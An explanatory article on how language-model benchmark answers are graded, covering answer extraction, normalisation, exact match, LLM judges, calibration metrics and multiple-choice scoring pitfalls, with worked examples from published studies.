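# Grading answers in language-model benchmarks by exact match, symbolic equivalence, LLM judges and test execution

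## What a grader does and what its labels are used for

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each stored with an answer that the benchmark's makers consider correct. Evaluators give the questions to a model and have each response graded as correct or incorrect. The score on a leaderboard is the percentage of responses graded correct. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from chemistry to philosophy, has about 14,000 questions, and evaluators run it on dozens of models. Hardly anyone reads that many responses one by one, so a program has to grade them, and it makes some mistakes.

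An *item* is one question together with whatever is needed to grade answers to it. The *reference answer* is the answer, or list of answers, that the benchmark treats as correct. The *grader* is the whole procedure that turns a model's response into a *correctness label*, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

### One question, from prompt to label

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems. In one of them, Peter buys 20 popsicles at 0.25 dollars each and 4 ice cream bars at 0.50 dollars each. The reference answer for the total he pays is 7. Suppose a model adds this up correctly and ends its response with "He paid 7.00 dollars in total."

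The grader starts with *extraction*, finding the part of the response that counts as the final answer. A common rule for arithmetic is to take the last number, here 7.00. The grader then applies *normalisation*, which removes differences in form such as capitals, spaces or currency signs. Finally, it compares the result with the reference answer and records a label. If normalisation doesn't remove trailing zeros, "7.00" and "7" are different strings, and a correct answer gets a 0.

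In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) examined responses from the public HELM leaderboard. They found that its grader accepted this answer without decimals and rejected it with them, although the question gives its prices with two decimals. The grader also failed to match "15.0" with "15", or "3 PM" with "15:00".

Extracting the last number in a response can give the wrong answer, because that number sometimes only restates a condition from the question, as Truong and colleagues also saw. More careful extractors try several patterns in order. The one in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks for a number after four hash signs, then for a number in a LaTeX box, then for the phrase "the answer is", and uses the last number only if all of these fail. When answers are in words, evaluators often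 use a language model to extract them, but it can also make mistakes. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, checked 200 graded answers and found one response that plainly answered "Singapore Island" but from which the extractor had returned nothing.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labels a response incorrect when extraction finds no answer, because it treats following a format instruction as part of a model's ability in a language. That is defensible, but it means the score depends on following the format as well as on answering correctly. For one small Google model, extraction failed on 97.99% of Korean responses and 13.33% of English ones. An improved Korean extractor brought the failure rate below 15% for every model, so most of the failed Korean responses had probably contained an answer.

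Too much normalisation can make a grader accept wrong answers. A rule that deletes punctuation, for example, turns −7 into 7 and 1.5 into 15. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka advises choosing the normalisation rules in advance to suit the task, and not adjusting them after seeing the model's mistakes.

Comparison goes wrong when the grader misjudges whether two answers mean the same thing. In the audit by Xi and colleagues, a response to a question about stadiums at the 2010 World Cup wrongly named Moses Mabhida Stadium. The language-model grader accepted the answer because it treated Moses Mabhida Stadium and Nelson Mandela Bay Stadium as the same stadium.

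Even a grader that compares answers perfectly will make mistakes if the reference answer is wrong, because it will reject the right answer and accept any response that repeats the error. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, cites estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten standard test sets and that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. On ArabicMMLU, a comparable exam in Arabic, wrong answer keys limit the achievable score to about 96%.

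Reference answers to hard questions are less reliable, because fewer people can check them. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions across many disciplines. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed only 668 of them without changes, revised another 1,143 and left 689 undecided. On items where the original question or reference answer was wrong, the accuracy of eight models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after revision. Some of that gain could reflect references moving towards what models tend to answer, because models helped to check items and suggest repairs, though human experts made the final decisions. Experts also make mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compares two independent corrections of the same 100 MMLU mathematics questions. They disagree on one question, where an expert had changed a correct answer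 to a wrong one.

The most harmful step varies a lot between benchmarks. Truong and colleagues found faults in about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions. About 28 were grading faults, one was an ambiguous question and one was a wrong key. A question with a grading fault may still yield the right label for most models. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had specialists review questions that a strong model seemed unable to answer. Grader errors were the main cause of these apparent failures on two benchmarks with rule-based graders. On a third, UGPhysics, the cause in 18 of the 22 cases was a defective question or reference answer. Across the three benchmarks, only 4 of 152 apparent failures were the model's own errors.

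### False rejections and false acceptances

Whatever step it comes from, a wrong label is one of two things. A *false rejection* is a correct answer labelled incorrect, and a *false acceptance* is an incorrect answer labelled correct. Here is an invented grader at work on 100 answers:

| | Label 1 | Label 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 54 | 6 false rejections | 60 |
| Answer is incorrect | 2 false acceptances | 38 | 40 |
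| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, here 54 of 60, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, here 38 of 40, or 95%. The benchmark would report an accuracy of 56% when the true accuracy is 60%. Eight labels are wrong, but the score is off by only four points because the two incorrect answers the grader accepts offset two of the six correct answers it rejects.

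The grader in the table agrees with the truth on 92% of answers, but that figure doesn't show whether the grader tends to be too strict or too lenient. Published checks often report only an overall agreement rate like this one. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), for example, gives 90–95% agreement between its grader and human experts.

Real graders can make far more errors of one kind than the other. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people judge 141 short factual answers, of which 115 were correct and 26 incorrect. Strict text matching rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the incorrect ones, so its sensitivity was 58% and its specificity 100%. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains a reference answer, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 incorrect ones, for a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity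 of 92%.

Estimating both figures requires checking accepted answers as well as rejected ones. To save their experts' time, Ansari and colleagues limited the audit on four of their six benchmarks to questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by the model. This method finds false rejections efficiently but cannot find false acceptances.

### Four families of grader

A benchmark's choice of grader depends mostly on the form of the answer. *Exact match* accepts an answer if it matches a reference answer character for character after normalisation. It is the usual choice for multiple-choice exams, trivia and simple arithmetic. *Symbolic equivalence* uses a computer algebra system to test whether two mathematical expressions are equal. This suits mathematics benchmarks, where the same answer can be written in different ways, such as P/(3√6) and √6P/18. An *LLM judge* is a language model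 instructed to decide whether a response is correct. Benchmarks with short factual or free-text answers, including Humanity's Last Exam, rely on this method. Programming benchmarks use *test execution*, which runs the code a model has written and checks its behaviour against tests.

Raschka uses a canonical form or an executable check when either can define correctness, and an LLM judge when valid answers differ in content and presentation. Some benchmarks use both kinds of grading, such as UGPhysics, which has an auxiliary LLM judge.

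### Accuracy and confidence

The most obvious use of the labels is to compute accuracy, the share of answers with label 1. People mostly use these scores to rank models, and the rankings can change easily when many models have similar scores near the top. Truong and colleagues note that an earlier revision of GSM8K, in which about 5% of the questions were found to be invalid, moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second place.

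The other use is to judge a model's *confidence*, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely an answer is to be correct. The model can state this number when asked, or evaluators can compute it from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of its answer. If two models are both right 90% of the time but only one gives low confidence to its mistakes, that one is more useful. This use of labels is much rarer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no measurement of confidence in the public reports on nine recent model families, although most of the benchmarks in those reports already supply the necessary labels.

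*Calibration* is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The term applies only to groups of answers.

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, puts a number on this. Evaluators sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

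ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

If 35 of 50 answers at confidence 0.9 are correct, and 30 of 50 at 0.6 are correct, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, and Xi and colleagues used 10.

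The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and the 0/1 label, computed without bins. Lower is better. At confidence 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a correct answer and 0.81 for an incorrect one, so the Brier score of the pair is their mean, 0.41.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. Suppose the correct answers have confidences 0.9 and 0.6 and the incorrect ones 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer has higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving every confidence would leave it at 0.75 because the order would stay the same.

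These measures can disagree sharply, so evaluators report more than one. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has a perfect ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, and its Brier score is 0.21. Real models tend to show the opposite pattern. When Xi and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-14B state its confidence on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, the AUROC was a respectable 0.825 but the ECE was 0.178. On the harder SimpleQA-Verified, where the model got under 7% of answers right, the ECE reached 0.661. All of these calculations assume the labels are correct, so the grader's errors affect the results.

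### Calibrators, and why they need two splits

Confidence that ranks answers well but runs too high is worth correcting. Evaluators can do this with a *calibrator*, a function from raw to adjusted confidence that they fit to answers that already have labels. The simplest is *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores (its logits) by one number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A single confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, so 0.9 becomes 0.75. *Platt scaling* has two parameters, one that multiplies the raw score and one that is added to it. *Isotonic regression* assumes no particular formula. It fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the steps to minimise the squared difference from the labels, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) explains.

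None of these is meant to change how answers are ranked. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that AUROC depends only on order, so a rescaling such as temperature scaling does not change it. Isotonic regression is a partial exception because it ties answers that fall on the same step.

Evaluators fit the calibrator on one set of labelled answers, the *calibration split*, and measure the result on another, the *test split*, because a calibrator can score perfectly on the data used to fit it. For example, if five answers have confidences 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and only the top two are correct, isotonic regression maps the lower three to 0 and the upper two to 1. The ECE and the Brier score on those five answers are then both 0, but the model's next answer at 0.8 could still be wrong. Isotonic regression always has an ECE of 0 on its fitting data, because each step equals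 the share of correct answers within it.

Guo and colleagues fitted two calibrators to the same held-out images for an image classifier with 100 classes. Matrix scaling, which has more than ten thousand parameters, raised the classifier's ECE on the test data from 16.53% to 25.49%. Temperature scaling, which has one parameter, lowered it from 16.53% to 1.26%.

scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, part of the guide to a widely used Python library, adds that the calibration split should also be separate from the model's training data. A model does better on examples it has trained on, so a calibrator fitted there would push confidences too close to 0 and 1. The guide recommends isotonic regression only above roughly 1,000 examples, which many benchmarks cannot spare.

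Choosing between calibrators is also a kind of fitting, so Feng and colleagues split their questions into 107 for fitting the maps, 48 for choosing among them and 90 for the test. The test split also needs to be large enough, because a small one can make good calibration look two or three times worse than it is. Xi and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.015 for one well-calibrated confidence score on 10,000 answers, but on random samples of 500 from the same pool it ranged from 0.028 to 0.053.

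## Grading multiple-choice answers

The reference answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so comparing it with the model's answer is trivial. Finding out which option the model chose is harder. Evaluators either compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, or let it write a response and extract a letter from the text.

### Comparing the probabilities of the options

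Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The simplest method ends the prompt with "Answer:" and takes whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D is most probable as the model's choice. This always produces an answer, even when the model would have written something else. In an example from Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the most probable next token was "Zygote", but the model was still marked correct because the correct letter was more probable than the other three.

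The grader can also score the text of each option. The probability of a whole option is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs. Each extra token usually lowers the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage. The common remedy is to divide by length, and this can reverse the result:

| Option | Tokens | Total log-probability | Log-probability per token |
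|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| Long | 6 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The grader picks the option whose log-probability is closer to zero. The short option is about seven times as probable as the long one in total, but the long one has the higher log-probability per token. If the long option is correct, the model scores 0 when the grader compares totals and 1 when it compares per-token values, although the model's probabilities are the same.

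Length can also be measured in different ways. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* points out that per-token averages depend on how a model splits text into tokens. The non-profit's widely used evaluation harness therefore divides an option's log-probability by its number of bytes, which is close to its number of characters. The harness reports the unnormalised result as "acc" and the normalised one as "acc_norm". Another method subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, to measure how much the question raises it. OpenAI used this method for GPT-3 on only three benchmarks, and the only reason EleutherAI could find was that it improved performance on them.

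Dividing by length doesn't reliably remove the bias. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that it often over-corrects and favours long answers. The paper's alternative starts from an explicit assumption about how likely each answer length is, and it showed less length bias than either standard rule. Wording can also affect scores, because a model may split its probability between "bath" and "bathtub" when only one of them is an option. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found that shifting probability onto the listed options doesn't always help, although many researchers had thought the split made models look worse than they are.

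### Three MMLU scores for one model

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that LLaMA's MMLU scores were much lower there than in the LLaMA paper. Hugging Face found that the two scores came from different graders. The LLaMA team had adapted MMLU's original code, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, which at the time scored each letter together with the full text of its option. Stanford's HELM used a third method, which required the model to generate the right letter and counted any other output as wrong. The prompts also differed slightly.

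Hugging Face then ran all three on the same models:

| Model | Letter probabilities (original) | Generated letter (HELM) | Letter and option text (harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

The two letter-based versions give nearly the same scores. Scoring the answer text instead of the letter lowered LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points and moved Falcon-40B from third place to first. It raised the scores of the weakest models, which had been close to the 25% expected from guessing. Perhaps these models could recognise a likely answer but not connect it to its letter.

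Contributors to the harness changed its MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began recomputing the leaderboard. Scores were still hard to compare a year later, when Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard with standard prompts and published every prompt and prediction. Hugging Face has since archived the Open LLM Leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

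### Extracting a letter from a response

Comparing letter probabilities doesn't work when a model reasons in writing before it answers, and companies don't always expose their models' token probabilities. Evaluators therefore often let the model write a full response, then search it for patterns such as "the answer is (C)".

The search for an answer letter can fail because the response contains no letter, contains several, or gives the words of an option instead. It can also pick up a letter that isn't an answer. The parser in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) has an exception for "A: Let's think step by step", which would otherwise be parsed as option A.

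Evaluation tools differ in how they handle a response when their patterns match several answer letters or none. If there are several matches, *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) takes the last one, while *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025) gives credit only if the extracted result contains exactly one letter. If there is no letter, *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) looks for the exact text of an option, but it reports that errors are still common even with this step and a dozen patterns. Other evaluators pass difficult responses to a language model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) has a language model read every response and uses patterns only as a backup.

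Some responses still yield no answer, and the rule for these can change the score a lot. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, with 70 correct letters, 20 incorrect ones and 10 responses from which the grader extracts nothing:

| Rule for the 10 responses | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as incorrect | *Promptception* (2025) | 70% |
| Pick a random option | *MMLU-Pro* (2024) | 72.5% on average |
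| Give each a quarter of a point | *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) | 72.5% |
| Leave them out | *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) | 77.8% |

Leaving responses out is the riskiest of these rules. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* left out 17% of responses on average because its patterns did not match the answer or the stated confidence. Some models had reached the length limit while still reasoning. This probably happens more often on hard questions, so the remaining questions would be easier than the full set.

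*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) measured how well extraction works. Four people picked out the intended answer in 1,000 of the MMLU responses collected from eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares patterns with xFinder, a language model built for extraction, and gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and here has a maximum of 100.

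| Prompt | Patterns find no answer | Patterns and people | xFinder and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer format | 0.6% | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Free response | 5.5% | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 8.2% | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |

The choice of extractor changed whether step-by-step reasoning appeared to help. When the patterns extracted the answers, models scored 57.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 57.7% with a fixed format. When xFinder extracted them, the scores were 60.3% and 58.0%.

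xFinder had its own weakness, which was accepting responses that contradicted themselves. One response argued that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then ended with "B. Africa". People labelled such responses as having no valid answer, but xFinder returned a letter. When Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 contradictory responses of this kind, the larger xFinder model flagged 1.9% of them. It also sometimes answered the question itself. Given deliberately ambiguous responses to MMLU questions, it often returned a letter anyway, and about 70% of those letters were correct. An extractor that does this gives the model credit for the extractor's own knowledge.

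### Sensitivity to the order of the options

A model can change its choice when the same options appear in a different order. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options through every position and counted the questions on which the chosen content did not stay the same throughout:

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge (school science) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 8% |
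| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 30% |

Reasoning before answering lowered the MMLU figure for GPT-4.1 mini to about 13%, but left Llama's at 53%. Llama's answers still changed with the order of the options, but reasoning almost removed its preference for particular positions.

Changes like these can cancel out in the total score. For *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. One small model lost 150 correct answers and gained 158, so its accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. Two small models switched between correct and incorrect on 25–30% of questions, and six much stronger ones on 0.5–6.2%. Some of these switches would have happened without shuffling, because the small models gave the same answer five times in a row on fewer than half the questions. Hanna and Feng ran their models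 at temperature 0, which removes most random variation, so their rates are better evidence of an effect of order.

Position bias is hard to detect in very strong models. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba that tried every order of the answer options on four models and could detect the bias only at accuracies of roughly 60–95%. Above that range, there are too few errors to show a pattern. Option order therefore probably matters little when ranking strong models, but it matters more when measuring confidence, which depends on the label of each answer and not only on the total score.

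Evaluators can ask each question once per rotation of the options and take a majority vote, which requires four times as many queries when there are four options. Reordering doesn't suit every question, since "all of the above" makes little sense as option A. Such questions can also make a model appear to have position bias. In Hanna and Feng's MMLU sample, an option of this type was correct on 41 questions, and on 37 of them it was option D. Without these questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy when D was correct rose from 77.4% to 82.6%.

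The examples in a prompt can also give away the answer. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) made up 1,000 questions from random words and marked a random option as correct. When the correct option was in the same position in the examples and the test question, some models scored above 95%. They propose replacing the letters with identical dashes, having the model write out its chosen option, and matching that text to the list by similarity. With this method, several models fell to nearly 25% on the random-word questions, while scores on real benchmarks dropped only slightly.

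### What a correct choice shows

If extraction works perfectly and the order of the options has no effect, the label reliably shows whether the model picked the correct option, but the model may still lack the knowledge the question tests.

It may have guessed. If a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among four options on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. An accuracy of 70% then means that k is 60%. The model knows 60 answers in 100 and gets 10 of the other 40 by luck. With n options, the correction is:

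share known = (accuracy − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard published scores adjusted in this way, including scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. In the forum thread *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user reports getting 18.61 for a Llama 2 model on MMLU-Pro, while the leaderboard showed 9.57. The formula explains the difference, since (18.61 − 10)/90 is 9.57%.

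This correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options, which is rarely true. If a model can always rule out two of the four options when it doesn't know the answer, it guesses correctly half the time, and 70% accuracy means it knows only 40% of the answers. The formula also can't identify which correct answers were lucky guesses, so those are still labeled 1.

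Guessing also sets a minimum for calibrated confidence. A random choice among four options is correct 25% of the time, so its calibrated confidence is 0.25. If the 70% model has confidence 1 in the 60 questions it can answer and 0.25 in the 40 it guesses, its expected calibration error is 0. If it gives its guesses a confidence of 0, the error is 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1, even though the zeros correctly mark the questions it can't answer. Four-option questions are therefore a poor test of confidence below 0.25.

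The options can also contain clues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On questions held back from training, it did much better than chance:

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
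| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

One MMLU-Pro question is about which cell components bacteria lack, and its correct option is far longer than the other nine. A language model wrote additional wrong options for the benchmark, which may have made the correct ones easier to spot.

These figures show that the clues exist, but not that models rely on them when they can read the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model may also infer from the options what the question probably was, and doing so takes some knowledge of the subject. *Artifacts or Abduction* examines this possibility.

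### Removing the options

Chandak and colleagues propose *answer matching*. The model answers the question without seeing any options, and a second language model decides whether the response means the same as the reference answer. They distinguish this from asking a judge to grade the response without a reference answer, which can require the judge to solve the problem.

They tested the idea first on hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, where a rule-based checker could supply the true labels. Their measure of agreement, Scott's pi, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

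π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each accept 70% of answers, they will agree on 58% by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). An observed agreement of 90% then gives a pi of 0.76. For the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Probability of each option's text, without showing the options | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
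| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching against the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching against the reference | 0.98 |

The 0.26 means that picking the right option was a poor guide to whether the model could produce the answer on its own, not that the grader misread the chosen letters. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but its free answer was wrong. Judging options separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but the questions marked correct often differed between the two methods.

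For questions in ordinary language, Chandak and colleagues made free-form versions of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They removed the options and kept the correct one as the reference answer. Two people graded about 800 responses from four strong models on each benchmark. They also marked which questions were specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. 493 of 800 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions met both criteria.

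On these questions, recent language models given a reference answer agreed with the two human graders about as closely as the graders agreed with each other. Judges without a reference did worse, and in more than 80% of their errors, the strongest of them accepted a wrong answer. Multiple-choice grading agreed least with the human grades. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20% across models when the options were removed, and some models changed rank.

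This is strong evidence that multiple choice overstates what models can answer unaided, but weaker evidence that matching labels answers correctly, because the human graders, two of the study's authors, also compared responses with the reference answer. If the reference was wrong, they and the matching model would make the same mistake.

### Reasons to keep multiple choice

Many multiple-choice questions can't be used without their options. Filtering them out removed a large share of the law, history and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, so a benchmark limited to free answers would lean towards science and mathematics. Some real tasks also consist of choosing from a list.

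Multiple-choice answers can be graded without an LLM judge, and once an evaluator has fixed the extraction rules, the same response always gets the same label. A model also can't get credit for a vague answer or for listing several possibilities, which a model that matches responses to a reference answer might accept. Chandak and colleagues did not test for such gaming, but they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer-matching scores so that readers can spot a suspicious gap between them.

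Cost is a weaker argument for multiple choice than it seems. Across 17 models, Chandak and colleagues found that matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with a large model as the matcher. When models reason in writing, most of the cost is in their responses, and these were longer with options than without. Models often solved the problem first and then went through the options when none matched their result. Comparing letter probabilities is still very cheap, because the model doesn't write anything.

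### Errors in the answer key

Removing the options doesn't correct a wrong answer key. Multiple-choice questions can also have two defensible options, or none. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a subset of MMLU that people checked by hand, tracing questions to their original source where they could. The paper found that the errors were hard to fix automatically.

Faulty questions are also hard to find automatically. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) looked for suspicious patterns in the probabilities that models gave to the options. Experts had found faults in 9 (2.4%) of the 373 MMLU questions that the paper could check against MMLU-Redux, but its method caught only two to four of the nine. The 2.4% error rate is lower than the 6.49% often cited for MMLU as a whole, though nine errors are too few for a precise estimate.

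For GPQA-Diamond, *FindTheFlaws* (2025) marked 7 of the 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable because its experts disagreed with the question writers. This mattered little when models got half the questions wrong. By September 2026, the top score listed in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) was 95.45%, or about nine questions wrong. If the disputed answer keys are mistaken, they could account for most of those nine, and differences between the best models' scores would be a poor measure of their knowledge of science. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

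## Grading trivia answers by matching text

A trivia question has a short answer, such as a name, a place or a date, and no options to choose from. The model answers in its own words, so the grader compares that answer with one or more reference answers. Matching text is fast and gives the same label every time. In *PEDANTS*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) timed it at about three seconds for 10,000 answers. But text matching rejects many correct answers, because a reference list contains only some of the ways to write an answer.

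### Normalisation and alias lists

Many trivia graders take their normalisation from SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. Naver's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset* applies four steps in this order:

1. Change all letters to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation.
3. Remove the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. Reduce each run of spaces to a single space and trim the ends.

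After these steps, "The Beatles!" and "beatles" are the same string. The steps occasionally merge different answers. For example, "Vitamin A" becomes "vitamin" because the script removes the "A" as an article.

TensorFlow's *Official evaluation script for v1.0 of the TriviaQA dataset* (2024) replaces punctuation with spaces, while the SQuAD rule deletes it. With spaces, "S-block" matches "s block" and 1.5 doesn't turn into 15, but "U.S." becomes "u s" and stops matching "US". Neither rule is better for every answer, and two evaluators who both report exact match can label the same response differently if they use different rules.

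Normalisation can't match two different names for the same thing, so TriviaQA also uses *alias lists*. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected about 95,000 questions and answers for *TriviaQA* from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. When an answer is the title of a Wikipedia article, the benchmark also accepts Wikipedia's other names for it. *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades* (2017) reports an average of 16 aliases per answer. The grader compares the response with every name on the list and keeps the best result.

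Aliases help most with things whose names have changed. *What's in a Name?* (2021), which adds aliases to other benchmarks, gives the example of Sun Life Stadium in Florida, also known as Joe Robbie Stadium, Pro Player Stadium and Land Shark Stadium. Some lists include misspellings, such as "Clevelnad" for Cleveland.

About 93% of the answers that Joshi and colleagues sampled were Wikipedia titles. The rest were numbers and free phrases, each with only one reference answer. If that answer is "9 kilometres", exact match rejects "nine kilometres" and "9 km".

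### Exact match, token F1 and containment

Besides exact match, there are two common ways to compare the normalised texts. *Containment* accepts a response if a reference appears anywhere inside it. *Judging the Judges* (2024) uses exact match and containment as baselines on TriviaQA. *Token F1* measures how many words the two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1:

precision = shared words / words in the response

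recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "New York City" and the response is "the city of New York", normalisation turns them into "new york city" and "city of new york". Exact match rejects the response because the two strings differ. Containment also rejects it, because "new york city" doesn't appear in the response. For token F1, three of the response's four words are in the reference, so precision is 3/4. All three of the reference's words are in the response, so recall is 1. The F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1), or about 0.86.

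An alias list that included "City of New York" would fix this case. Without one, here is how the three methods treat some possible answers to the question of which city was the first US capital under the Constitution:

| Response | Correct? | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yes | Accept | Accept | 1.00 |
| the city of New York | Yes | Reject | Reject | 0.86 |
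| It was New York City. | Yes | Reject | Accept | 0.75 |
| Many say New York City, but it was Philadelphia. | No | Reject | Accept | 0.50 |
| Kansas City | No | Reject | Reject | 0.40 |

Containment wrongly accepts the response about Philadelphia because the right name is in it, even though the model rejects that name. A simple containment check can also match part of a word, accepting "Nigeria" when the reference is "Niger". Requiring whole words prevents this mistake but not the one about Philadelphia.

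Containment works fairly well when responses are short. For *No Dataset Needed for Downstream Knowledge Benchmarking*, Simione (2024) told ten chat models to give only the answer to each trivia question, then graded 970 of their responses by hand. Containment gave the right label for 90.5% of them. It wrongly rejected "zambia and zimbabwe" because the reference was "zimbabwe and zambia".

Token F1 gives partial credit, so someone must choose a cut-off to turn it into a correctness label. In the table above, any cut-off between 0.50 and 0.75 would separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones. However, no cut-off would correctly grade both of two examples that Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) give in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. For a computer-science question whose reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP", the wrong answer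 "P is not equal to NP" has an F1 above 0.8. For the question of whether Nikola Tesla graduated from university, the reference is "no", and the correct answer "He never graduated from the university" has an F1 of 0.

### Why exact match rejects correct answers

Nearly all of exact match's errors are rejections of correct answers. It rejects a correct answer whenever the wording isn't on the list of accepted answers, which happens often. It accepts an incorrect answer only if the reference is wrong or normalisation has turned two different answers into the same text, and both are uncommon.

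Exact match caused fewer problems when question-answering systems copied a few words out of a passage, because those were often the words the benchmark's makers had marked as the answer. Chat models write full sentences, which almost never match the reference answer exactly.

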